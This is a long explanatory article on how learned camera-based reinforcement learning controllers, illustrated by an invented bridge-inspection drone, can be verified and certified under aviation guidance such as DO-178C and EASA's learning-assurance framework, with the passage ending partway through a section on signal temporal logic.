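# Verifying Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Safety-Critical Systems

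## Camera-based controllers learned by trial and error

A vision-based reinforcement learning controller uses a neural network to turn camera images into commands for a car, a robot or a drone. Developers let the network practise, usually in a simulator, while an algorithm adjusts it according to how well each attempt went, so nobody writes its behaviour down as rules. These machines are called cyber-physical systems because their software senses and moves physical things. The learned function from observation to action is the *policy*. The *controller* is the policy together with the ordinary software that feeds it images and carries out its actions.

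Deciding whether such a controller is fit to fly near people or drive among them is harder than it is for conventional software. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, gave two reasons. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are opaque to debugging. The policy is also learned by trial and error, which in their view demands rigorous verification of its behaviour before it controls any safety-critical physical system. The network is opaque because no single line of code that a reviewer could check keeps the drone off the wall. And because training only raises a score, no document specifies what the network should do in each situation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also raises the problem of opacity in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which calls learned models more difficult to verify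 than rule-based software.

### Learning from reward

In the chapter *Reinforcement Learning and Trustworthy Autonomy*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) explain reinforcement learning with the example of a drone in AirSim, a flight simulator from Microsoft. Three cubes hang at random positions ahead of the drone, which collects a cube by flying into it. At each time step, the policy receives an *observation*, here a picture from the front camera, and returns an *action* (left, forward or right). The simulator then supplies the next picture and a *reward*, which is 1 if the move collected a cube and 0 otherwise. A complete run, called an *episode*, ends when no cubes remain, the drone leaves the permitted area or it reaches a limit on steps.

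Chance enters at several points, so the same policy can have good and bad episodes. The aim of training is therefore to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts; s is the observation at each step, a the action, r the reward, and T the number of steps. E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. A policy can have a high average and still be unsafe. One that collects all three cubes in 99 episodes out of 100, but hits a wall and collects nothing in the other, scores 2.97. One that always collects two cubes and never hits anything scores 2. Training therefore favours the first policy unless the developer penalises collisions in the reward, and even then collecting more cubes can make up for collisions.

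The simplest way to climb towards a higher J is an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, which Luo and colleagues used. One update goes like this. The drone flies an episode with its current weights while software records every picture, action and reward. For each step the algorithm then works out which small change to the weights would have made the chosen action more probable, given that picture. It multiplies the change by a credit, a number that reflects how much reward followed. Finally it adds up these changes over the whole episode, scales the sum by a small number called the learning rate, and adds the result to the weights:

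θ ← θ + α · Σₜ gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability, gₜ is the credit, and α is the learning rate. The drone then flies again with the updated weights.

For example, suppose the network's raw outputs for one picture are 2 for left, 1 for forward and 0 for right. The softmax formula raises e to the power of each output and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Suppose the random draw then selects forward and the credit is +1. If the learning rate is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the update acts directly on the raw outputs, the probability of forward rises from 24 to 27 per cent. With a credit of −1, it would fall to 22 per cent.

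*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the plain version of the algorithm credits every action in an episode in proportion to the same total reward, so a poor action in a successful flight becomes more probable along with the good ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the algorithm as raising the probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering it for those that lead to low ones. With rewards of only 0 and 1, however, no total is negative, so no action's probability is pushed down. To address both problems, Luo and colleagues gave each action credit only for rewards that came after it, and discounted later rewards. With a discount rate of 0.9, an action taken two steps before the successful one gets a credit of 0.81. They also subtracted the episode's mean credit, so that actions with below-average credit become less probable. They still had to set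 the learning rate by experiment, and one of their policies almost stopped turning left because too high a rate had fixed it on early successes to the right and ahead.

REINFORCE needs no equations of flight. The probability of an episode depends on both the policy and the physics, but the physics does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient. This makes training easier, but it also lets a developer finish training without writing down a model of the drone and its surroundings. Anyone who later wants to prove something about the drone will have to supply that model.

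### From a picture to an action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a small network built for seven video games. Software first converts each screen to greyscale, then shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's first layer has 16 filters, each an 8-by-8 grid of weights that slides across the picture four pixels at a time. At each stop, the filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, which is high when they resemble a certain pattern. Negative sums become zero. The second layer applies 32 smaller filters to these results, so it responds to combinations of patterns. The next layer has 256 units, each connected to everything in the second layer, and the final layer has one output for each available action.

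That network's outputs were estimates of future reward, and the program normally took the action with the highest estimate. A policy trained with REINFORCE can use the same layers, with a softmax at the end to turn the outputs into probabilities.

A single image may show where a ball is but not which way it is moving, and Mnih and colleagues observed that many different states of a game look the same on screen. They therefore used the last four frames together as input. Luo and colleagues gave their drone no memory, so they had to adapt the simulator. A cube that the drone had already passed could still lie beside it, out of view, and the drone might collect it by accident when moving sideways and be rewarded for something the camera had not shown. To prevent this, they made cubes vanish once passed and widened the camera's field of view from 90 to 135 degrees. This limitation also matters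 for verification, because if two physical situations produce the same input, the policy has to treat them alike, even where one of them calls for backing away.

### A bridge drone and its closed loop

In an invented example, a drone inspects a bridge with a greyscale camera of 84 by 84 pixels and must stay at least 2 m from the structure throughout. Its policy makes 10 decisions a second, or 6,000 in a 10-minute flight. The policy is the network just described, with four stacked frames as input and three outputs, which move the drone towards the structure, along it or away from it. The network has 676,915 weights, none of which represents the 2 m limit. The four frames span 0.3 seconds, so a gust that struck a second ago affects the input only through where it has pushed the drone.

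A policy can use the softmax probabilities to choose an action in two ways. A *stochastic* policy draws its action at random according to them, which is useful in training because an algorithm can't learn about actions that never occur. A *deterministic* policy always returns the same action for the same input, for instance the most probable one. If the invented drone's policy is stochastic and gives a wrong move a probability of 0.1 per cent at each of the 6,000 decisions in a flight, the drone will make about six wrong moves per flight, and the chance of a flight without any is about 0.25 per cent. From here on, the drone uses a deterministic policy that picks the most probable action. Its flights will still differ because of changes in wind and light.

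However the policy picks an action, that action moves the drone and changes what the camera sees, and the new picture determines the next action. This cycle is the *closed loop*, and it is the main reason why the network's accuracy on a fixed set of photographs is a poor guide to how the drone will fly. Suppose the invented drone is holding a distance of 3 m, and a patch of glare causes one poor decision that leaves it 1 cm too close. Every later picture is then taken from a slightly different place. If the policy's responses shrink the offset by 5 per cent at each decision, it is below a millimetre after 45 decisions. If they instead enlarge the same 1 cm error by 5 per cent at each decision, it passes 1 m after 95 decisions, and the drone has broken its 2 m limit within ten seconds of the glare.

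Real offsets don't necessarily grow at a steady rate. As the drone strays, it may reach viewpoints that were rare in training, where there is less reason to trust the policy. Mnih and colleagues warn of a related problem that can arise during learning. If a program currently rates moving left as its best action, scenes from the left-hand side will dominate its training data. A policy under test also influences which images it receives.

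### Frozen policies, and what it means to verify one

A controller can stop learning before it enters service or continue learning while in use. If it stops, its weights stay fixed and the policy is called *frozen*. From here on, "policy" means a frozen policy unless stated otherwise.

A policy is frozen before verification so that the evidence continues to apply to it. Under NASA's guidance on product verification, engineers verify a design once, however many units they build, as long as the design does not change. A policy that keeps learning changes its design with every update, and one REINFORCE step can alter all 676,915 weights of the invented drone's network, so evidence gathered before the update would describe a controller that no longer exists. However, a frozen policy will not adapt if its environment changes. The standard theory assumes that the probabilities governing the environment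 stay fixed, but Luo and colleagues warn that in an emergency they may shift from what training covered, so that following the policy blindly could be disastrous. They expected any real application to have safety mechanisms around it.

*Verification* shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while *validation* shows that the requirements fit the real use. NASA expresses the difference as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers also validate models, such as simulators, by checking that they match the world. *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance, after the developer submits the evidence, that the product meets the applicable rules.

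Verifying the invented drone means checking whether it keeps 2 m away from the bridge in the conditions its developer has declared. Validating it means checking whether 2 m is enough when a lorry passes and the deck shakes. The drone may pass verification and still be unsafe because 2 m was too close. NASA lists four ways to verify a system, namely test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. Inspection means looking at the finished article or its drawings, and it loses the most usefulness of the four when the article is a table of weights.

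### Where such controllers stand in 2026

In driving, reinforcement learning often trains only part of the system. According to *DriveZero* (2026), most systems that go straight from sensors to vehicle motion learn by imitating logs of human driving. *DriveZero* replaces the human with a teacher network of 5.7 million weights, which learns to drive from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic built from recorded journeys. The teacher receives a structured description of the scene instead of camera images, and outputs probability distributions over how sharply to change acceleration and how fast to turn the wheels. A second network, which is meant for the vehicle and has only cameras, then learns from the teacher's driving.

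The paper trains a teacher on clean data first because trial and error needs an enormous number of attempts, and rendering realistic images for each one takes a lot of computation. Evidence that the teacher drives well does not carry over to the camera network, which can misread a scene that the teacher received as clean data, so a verifier needs to examine the camera network itself. *CLEAR* (2026), *RAD-2* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) are also about scaling up reinforcement learning for driving, the last with policies that practise against one another. The field is active, but research papers are weaker evidence than a fleet on the road would be.

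The evidence for robots and inspection drones is older and thinner. In 2018, Luo and colleagues described robotics and infrastructure inspection as applications with exciting potential, which was a prediction rather than a report of actual use. They used reinforcement learning to train their own drone's whole policy, from pixels to choice of move, but the drone existed only in a simulator. It had three moves to choose from, and ordinary code turned each one into a change of position, so the set-up was very different from flying beside a real bridge in wind.

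Aviation regulators do not yet cover the method either. EASA's concept paper defines reinforcement learning but leaves its treatment to a later update. The agency's 2025 consultation proposal still covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A drone built with the *DriveZero* method would be hard to classify, because its camera network learns from examples, as in supervised learning, but the examples come from a teacher that learned by trial and error. The invented bridge drone is easier to classify because reinforcement learning trained its whole policy, but its developer has no finished European guidance for that.

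## What certification asks for and what a learned network cannot supply

Conventional airborne software already has finished guidance, mainly DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, call it the classic example of a standard that both EASA and its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accept. A small inspection drone may well fly under lighter rules, and cars and factory machines have their own, but DO-178C is stricter and so shows most clearly what a network lacks.

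DO-178C sorts software into five levels, from Level A, where a fault could lead to a catastrophe, down to Level E, where a fault has no effect on safety. The developer has to show more at higher levels.

### From a requirement to a line of code

The developer starts with system requirements, which describe the whole aircraft or drone. Engineers turn those that concern the software into high-level requirements, which specify what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them alone. Testers derive their tests from the requirements rather than the code, because a test based on the code would only confirm that the code behaves as written. *Traceability* is the record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Structural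 coverage* measures how much of the code those tests execute.

Suppose, as a variant of the invented bridge drone, that ordinary code keeps the distance with a laser rangefinder. The system requirement is still to stay at least 2 m from the structure. Engineers work out that braking and measurement error can use up 0.5 m, so the high-level requirement is to move away whenever the measured distance is below 2.5 m. A programmer writes this:

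```
1  if bench_test:
2      move = TOWARDS
3  elif distance < 2.5:
4      move = AWAY
5  elif distance > 3.5:
6      move = TOWARDS
7  else:
8      move = ALONG
```

The trace record for the invented code is short:

| Requirement | Lines | Test distance | Expected move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 m, move away | 3–4 | 2.4 m | Away |
| Above 3.5 m, move towards the bridge | 5–6 | 3.6 m | Towards |
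| Otherwise, move along the bridge | 7–8 | 3.0 m | Along |

All three tests pass, but they never execute line 2, and no requirement leads to it. An engineer who finds such a gap has to determine whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there. Here the programmer has left in a bench-test setting that would send the drone towards the bridge if anything switched it on. Coverage is valuable because it lets the engineer find this fault without having to imagine it first.

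The required structural coverage depends on the level. The standard requires none at Level D. Level C requires tests that execute every statement. Level B also requires them to make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and Level A further requires them to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a check such as "distance below 2.5 m or wind above 8 m/s", three tests are enough for Level A: one where only the distance is too short, one where only the wind is too strong, and one where neither is true.

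Engineers also evaluate equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. If the hypothetical rangefinder reports 9,999 when it receives no echo, line 5 sends the drone towards a bridge whose distance it cannot measure. A test with that value would expose the problem, and the engineers would add a requirement for handling missing echoes.

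Even if every trace is in order and every test passes, the drone can still break its limit, for example if braking takes 0.8 m instead of the assumed 0.5 m. But a reviewer who doubts the 0.5 m figure can find it easily, because it appears in only one requirement and one line of code.

### The same steps on 676,915 weights

If the camera policy replaces the eight lines, the high-level requirement can stay as it is. The chain first breaks at the low-level requirement, which should specify for a programmer which pictures call for a move away. Nobody can write that requirement, and training produces the weights without it.

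Tracing requirements to individual weights also fails. The network applies each of the 16 filters in its first layer at 400 places in every picture, so a single weight in one of them takes part in every decision the drone makes, whether the bridge is 2 m or 10 m away. The same weight helps produce moves away from the bridge, towards it and along it. A trace from the 2.5 m requirement therefore leads to all 676,915 weights, and a trace back from any weight leads to every requirement. The record would be complete, but a reviewer could not use it to find anything.

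Coverage has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and processing one image executes all of them. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a developer can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage with a single test case. An unexecuted line revealed the leftover setting in the laser code, but a network could have learned something equally dangerous without leaving any line unexecuted.

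Treating a network's weights as data rather than code does not make them verifiable. DO-178C provides for verifying the tables of numbers in ordinary airborne software, but that works because each number has a meaning. For example, if a braking table gives a stopping distance of 0.4 m at a speed of 2 m/s, an engineer can check that entry against a measured stop. There is nothing outside the network to check a policy weight of 0.037 against.

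### The argument from opacity

People often summarize these difficulties by saying that neural networks are black boxes, so nobody can certify them. For the hypothetical drone, this argument has four premises.

1. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, or a weight to a particular requirement.
2. Structural coverage of a network does not reveal what the tests have missed.
3. Without traces and coverage, the developer has no way to exclude unintended functions, meaning behaviour that nobody asked for.
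4. Testing every possible input would exclude them, but a single greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels has more than 10^16,992 possible values.

Supposedly, the developer therefore cannot show, as certification requires, that the software does what the requirements state and nothing harmful beyond that. EUROCAE and SAE International, the two bodies now writing an aviation standard for machine learning, raised similar concerns in a joint statement in 2021. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it, the statement concluded only that traditional methods are not sufficient *on their own*, which leaves room for other evidence.

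Developers can't trace a requirement to individual weights, but they can trace how the network was trained and tested. EASA's guidance has them document the route from raw data through each training run to the delivered model, so that an auditor can look for the cause of an anomaly. The invented drone's developer could record that a requirement about passing lorries led to 500 simulated training flights with lorries and 100 different test flights with them. This record shows what the developer tried to teach the network, but not what it learned.

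The developer can also shrink the part that is hard to trace. If a network only estimates the distance from the picture, and ordinary code compares that estimate with 2.5 m, lines 3 to 8 return and can be traced as before. Only the distance estimate remains opaque, and testers can check it with a laser. A policy that maps pixels directly to moves lacks this advantage, so the premise is partly an objection to that design and not only to neural networks.

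Bezzecchi and colleagues' premise that every input exercises all the neurons "to some degree" needs rewording, because a unit in the drone's network outputs zero when its sum is negative, so each picture leaves some units switched off. Researchers have used this to define new coverage measures, such as the share of units that the tests have switched on at least once. Switching on each unit once may take only a few pictures, but the 9,248 units in the drone's three hidden layers allow up to 2^9,248 combinations of on and off, a number with 2,784 digits and far too many to test. No requirement states when a given unit should be on, so a unit that never switches on doesn't indicate any particular problem, whereas an unexecuted line in the laser code indicated a missing test, a missing requirement or leftover code. Coverage of the network can therefore be measured, but the result is no longer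 connected to the requirements, and that connection was the reason for measuring it.

Developers can exclude some unintended functions. The drone's network can only choose among three moves. Suppose ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test, limits the drone to 1 m/s. Then no pattern of weights can make it fly at 20 m/s or stop its motors in mid-air. At ten decisions a second, each move covers 10 cm, so one wrong move from 3 m away does no harm, but ten in a row bring the drone to its limit. Developers must still exclude long runs of wrong moves, which is hard but much narrower than excluding every unintended function. Mathematical proofs can also rule out wrong outputs for a stated set of pictures. But developers lack a general method, like coverage, for finding unwanted behaviour nobody had thought of. The policy described earlier had almost stopped turning left, and its developers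 could see this fault in its flights but would not have found it by inspecting the weights.

The arithmetic against exhaustive testing is correct. A picture with 7,056 pixels and 256 possible values per pixel can take about 10^16,992.5 forms, and the four stacked frames that the policy receives can take more than 10^67,970. But nobody tests conventional software exhaustively either. A program with just two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10^38 input combinations. Testers of the laser code need only a few distances because anyone reading the code can see that it treats every distance between 2.5 m and 3.5 m alike. Nobody can find such groups by reading a network, so the real problem is again opacity, and the huge number of possible inputs adds little to it.

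The number also includes pictures that no camera will take, most of which look like static. It would be fairer to count scenes. If ten quantities, such as distance, heading and the height of the sun, determine what the invented drone sees, and each takes 20 values, there are about 10^13 scenes. At ten a second, testing them all would take some 32,000 years, but a simulator running 10,000 times faster would finish in about three years. Even then, the developer would have tested only points on a grid, with no assurance that the policy behaves the same way between them.

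So the argument shows that DO-178C's usual evidence loses its force when the implementation is a network. Its conclusion also suggests that no other evidence could serve the same purpose, which the argument does not establish.

### Two obstacles that a readable network would still face

Two difficulties blamed on opacity would remain even if the network were readable. If the drone's policy were translated into 10,000 readable rules about the brightness of groups of pixels, a reviewer could follow every rule but still could not decide whether the rules were correct, because no document defines "obstacle" in terms of pixels. The requirement to stay 2 m from the structure does not specify whether a pier in fog, a cable one pixel wide or the shadow of a girder counts as an obstacle. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that developers may find it difficult to describe the behaviour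 of learned systems fully by breaking requirements down step by step, as they would for conventional systems.

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Nobody can read the network's weights, but the older algorithm can provide a reference answer for comparison. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance.

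This example should be treated with some caution because Cofer, one of the three people who report it, works for Collins, and because the function is advisory and classed as Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage anyway. It does show that opacity alone need not prevent approval, but it offers little help with a camera policy that steers.

The second difficulty is statistical. Suppose a controller has learned a single rule from training data, which is to move the drone away when more than 31 per cent of the picture is dark. Anyone can read this rule, but reading it does not show whether the threshold is right. The threshold is right only to the extent that the training data resemble the bridges the drone will meet. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the related point that a trained model's outputs are not random, since it responds consistently to similar inputs, but its logic comes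 from correlations in data rather than from requirements that a person wrote.

Progress on one of these problems does not necessarily solve the others. Better tools for looking inside networks could make them less opaque, but would not provide the missing definition. A larger and more varied set of images might improve the statistics without making the weights any easier to interpret.

### Certifying properties, or behaviour within declared limits

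One reply to the argument from opacity is that traceability was only a means to an end. The Overarching Properties, which specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry developed from the mid-2010s, are based on this view. They replace a list of prescribed activities with three properties that a finished product must have. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely describes what people want from the product. *Correctness* means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect. A developer may use any convincing evidence to argue that a product has these properties.

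This makes certification easier for the invented drone, since nobody has to link a weight to a requirement. But the missing definition of an obstacle is still a problem for intent. Opacity is still a problem for innocuity, which concerns the parts of the product that the definition does not require, because nobody can say which of the 676,915 weights those are. The developer would have to argue about outputs instead, for instance from the three available moves and the speed limit.

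In its plans for machine learning, the FAA also leans towards judging the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in meetings with industry, it named characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. They include the expected error, the confidence in that figure, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data across all valid inputs. Sensitivity is easy to test in a camera policy, since a tester can brighten a picture slightly and see whether the move changes. Completeness is much harder to show. An engineer can plot the data for a function of three numbers and look for gaps, but nobody has a comparable map of all valid pictures of bridges.

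EASA starts from the development process. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs. Traditional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a maker of aircraft vision systems, includes a diagram of the W-shaped cycle.

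For a drone with a supervised network, the work would go roughly like this. In the first V, the developer derives requirements for the network, then collects and checks pictures that represent the intended conditions. The developer then chooses the network and training settings, trains the model, and checks it on pictures not used in training. In the second V, engineers convert the model to run on the drone's processor, verify the converted version, and test the whole drone against its system requirements.

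The conversion needs a separate check because a small processor may round numbers more coarsely. Suppose the invented network's two highest outputs are 1.02 for moving away and 1.00 for moving along. If the onboard version rounds to steps of 0.05, both become 1.00, and the move depends on how the program breaks ties. EASA's objective LM-06 requires the developer to show that such a conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour.

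Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, that is, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data. A textbook bound shows the difficulty. Let H be the number of different networks that training could return, ε the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Then a sufficient number of independent training pictures is

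n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

If each of the drone's weights is a 32-bit number, H can be as large as 2^21,661,280, and ln H is about 15 million. For a gap of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 75 billion pictures. Mathematicians have sharper bounds, and testing a finished network on fresh pictures takes far fewer of them. But the usual guarantees assume that the new pictures come from the same distribution as the old ones. MLEAP, an EASA research project, has looked for practical ways to meet the objective.

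EASA's approach depends on the declared domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the agency's newest concept paper, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead for bounded, managed uncertainty. According to the post, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. No one can link a given output to a rule, but the developer can show that the output occurred within limits supported by evidence.

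Suppose the hypothetical drone's developer declares that it will operate only in daylight, on dry concrete bridges and in wind below 8 m/s. This limits the conditions the developer has to verify and tells the operator when not to fly. But the policy receives pixels rather than labels such as "daylight" and "dry". Low sun on pale concrete counts as daylight, yet it may produce images unlike any in the training data. The declared domain is a good substitute for traceability only if its terms cover whatever changes the network's behaviour, and with an opaque network the developer has to find that out by testing.

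### What reinforcement learning adds

Learning assurance developed around supervised learning, where each training picture comes with a correct answer. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. When a picture shows a pier 2.8 m ahead, moving away and moving along it may be equally good, and which is better can depend on a gust two seconds later. Reinforcement learning therefore has no direct equivalent of the test-set error rate, the basic measurement in supervised learning. The developer can count the flights that broke the 2 m limit but often cannot identify which decision was wrong.

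Because the policy's own moves determine which pictures it sees, a developer cannot inspect the training data before training begins. If the invented drone trains for 10,000 full flights, it receives 60 million pictures, and a different random seed would have produced a different 60 million and a different policy. EASA's data objectives for supervised learning call for developers to curate and document their data sets and to check them for completeness, accuracy and labelling. The drone's pictures have no labels to check, and the developer can curate only the simulated bridges, weather settings and starting positions that generate them.

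Test data become outdated for the same reason. If version 2 takes corners more tightly than version 1, the images recorded on version 1's flights contain few of the views that version 2 will encounter, and the developer has to repeat the flight tests.

Reinforcement learning also depends on a simulator and a reward function, which have no exact counterpart in supervised learning. Suppose the simulator renders all concrete as matt, and the policy learns that bright areas are open sky. The policy would then mistake a wet pier that reflects the sun for a gap. It would still pass tests in the same simulator, because they would include no reflective concrete. The reward function acts as a second set of requirements, which may conflict with the written ones. If the reward is 1 for each metre inspected and −10 for each breach of the 2 m limit, a shortcut past a pier that breaches the limit once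 but leaves time to inspect 12 more metres gives a net reward of 2. A reviewer who reads only the written requirement will miss this conflict.

Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, covers both items in separate steps of a six-step process. The first step covers requirements, the second covers the algorithm and the simulation environment, and the third covers reward and cost functions together with safety requirements. The last three steps are training, evaluation of the trained agent, and comparison and qualification. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for safety arguments, to the same kind of system.

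In principle, a crude simulator or a clumsy reward does no harm if independent tests show that the resulting frozen policy is good. EASA's guidance supports this view. It favours minimising reliance on the training environment and concentrates on the fixed model that flies. Under objective LM-03, the developer has to qualify the training environment only when claiming credit for it. But the independent tests have to take place outside the simulator, and flying thousands of times close to a real bridge is slow and risky. A developer who returns to the simulator for testing still has to show that it matches the world.

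### Where the guidance stands

EASA's first concept paper on machine learning covered Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a person (Aviation Today, 2021, reporting on a preview). Issue 02, published in March 2024, added Level 2, in which AI and people work as a team. These levels measure how much authority people hand over to AI and are separate from DO-178C's Levels A to E. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Until formal rules arrive, the agency can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document for settling open questions with one applicant.

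EASA moved towards formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a consultation proposal that leaves reinforcement learning for later. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Reinforcement learning is left out because the project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September as moving towards requirements for individual domains.

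Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), it also adds symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 03 fits the bridge drone better than any earlier guidance. The drone resembles Level 2 if a pilot watches and can override each move, and belongs in Level 3 if there is no such pilot.

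The announcement does not set out the objectives for reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the opening chapters as basing assurance on the correctness, completeness and representativeness of training data, scenarios or knowledge. Scenarios are the natural thing to check for a policy that learns in a simulator, but a blog's paraphrase is weak evidence of what EASA will expect of an applicant. Comments closed on 12 August 2026 and a consolidation phase follows, so the objectives may still change.

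Early approvals will also exclude the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning components are below Levels A and B and were trained offline with supervised learning. A learned component does not get a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. According to the blog post, Proposed Issue 03 could allow a one-level reduction for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, within firm limits and never for the most catastrophic failures. The FAA has published a roadmap instead of detailed rules and decides on methods project by project, starting with low-criticality uses of frozen models.

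Both authorities have helped develop a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. Its first edition will cover only Levels C and D. The FAA has reservations about the standard's emphasis on the development process over the finished product, while EASA worries mainly about timing.

EASA's worry has proved justified. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and in the same month SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. By June 2026, a workshop presentation from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety applications, gave the target as the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish a separate report on reinforcement learning,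 and the gaps ED-324 leaves for it, by 30 June 2027.

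## Writing requirements that a learned controller can be tested against

Although the standards for reinforcement learning are still drafts, a developer must write down what the drone has to do in terms that a tester can check without inspecting the network's internals. For the hypothetical bridge drone, "stay at least 2 m from the structure" is almost testable, but it lacks the conditions in which it applies, a way to judge a whole flight, and the failure rate the developer will tolerate.

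### From the hazard to a declared domain

Safety engineers start with the hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. For the invented drone, the hazard is flying so close to the bridge that a gust or a late correction could drive a rotor into the concrete, and the drone would then fall on whatever is below. The 2 m limit makes this hazard measurable once the developer defines the distance, which here runs from the nearest rotor tip to the nearest part of the bridge, including cables and scaffolding.

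The developer also has to work out how the controller could cause the hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The paper corrects an earlier analysis that equated a missing alert with the loss of the alert function. A network can miss a sign while the camera, the computer and the warning system all work normally. Similarly, the invented drone's electronics can detect a controller that stops responding, but they would not flag one that keeps returning "towards".

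The formal name for the declared domain is the *operational design domain*. The invented drone's first version was too vague, so its developer now writes this:

| Condition | Declared limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Sun at least 15° above the horizon and 30° away from the camera's line of sight | Flight planner, from date, time and heading |
| Weather | Wind below 8 m/s, no rain or fog | Wind gauge and operator |
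| Surface | Dry concrete, no loose sheeting | Operator's inspection before the flight |
| Speed | At most 1 m/s | Flight software |
| Camera | Clean lens, at most one lost frame in 10 seconds | Test picture before take-off, then a frame counter |

The last column matters because an operator can't stay within a limit that nobody can check. The developer also needs to record how often each condition will occur. As Pai points out, a frozen model gives the same answer to the same input every time, so its failure probability depends on how often it receives inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose the hypothetical drone breaches its limit in 1 flight in 2,000 when the sun is low but still within the domain, and in 1 flight in 100,000 otherwise. If a tenth of its flights have low sun, the overall rate is about 0.6 breaches per 10,000 flights. An operator who flies mostly in winter might have low sun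 on 30 per cent of flights, which would raise the rate for the same policy to about 1.6 per 10,000 without the drone leaving the domain.

The document therefore changes during development. If tests reveal trouble with patches of shade, the developer can exclude them from the domain or retrain the policy, but must update the table either way. Pai would also include abnormal inputs in the domain, arguing that fragility under disturbed inputs usually means the input description was inadequate.

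### "Always at least 2 m away"

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold at one moment, for instance d(t) − 2 ≥ 0, where d(t) is the invented drone's distance from the bridge in metres. Words such as "always" and "eventually" extend the comparison over an interval. For a ten-minute flight the requirement becomes:

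always, from 0 to 600 s: d(t) − 2 ≥ 0

The logic also assigns each flight a *robustness value*, which is positive if the flight met the requirement and negative if it broke it. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules for computing it. A simple comparison has the value of its left-hand side, here d(t) − 2. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval and "eventually" the largest. The robustness value ρ of a flight is therefore its smallest distance minus 2 m:

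ρ = min d(t) − 2

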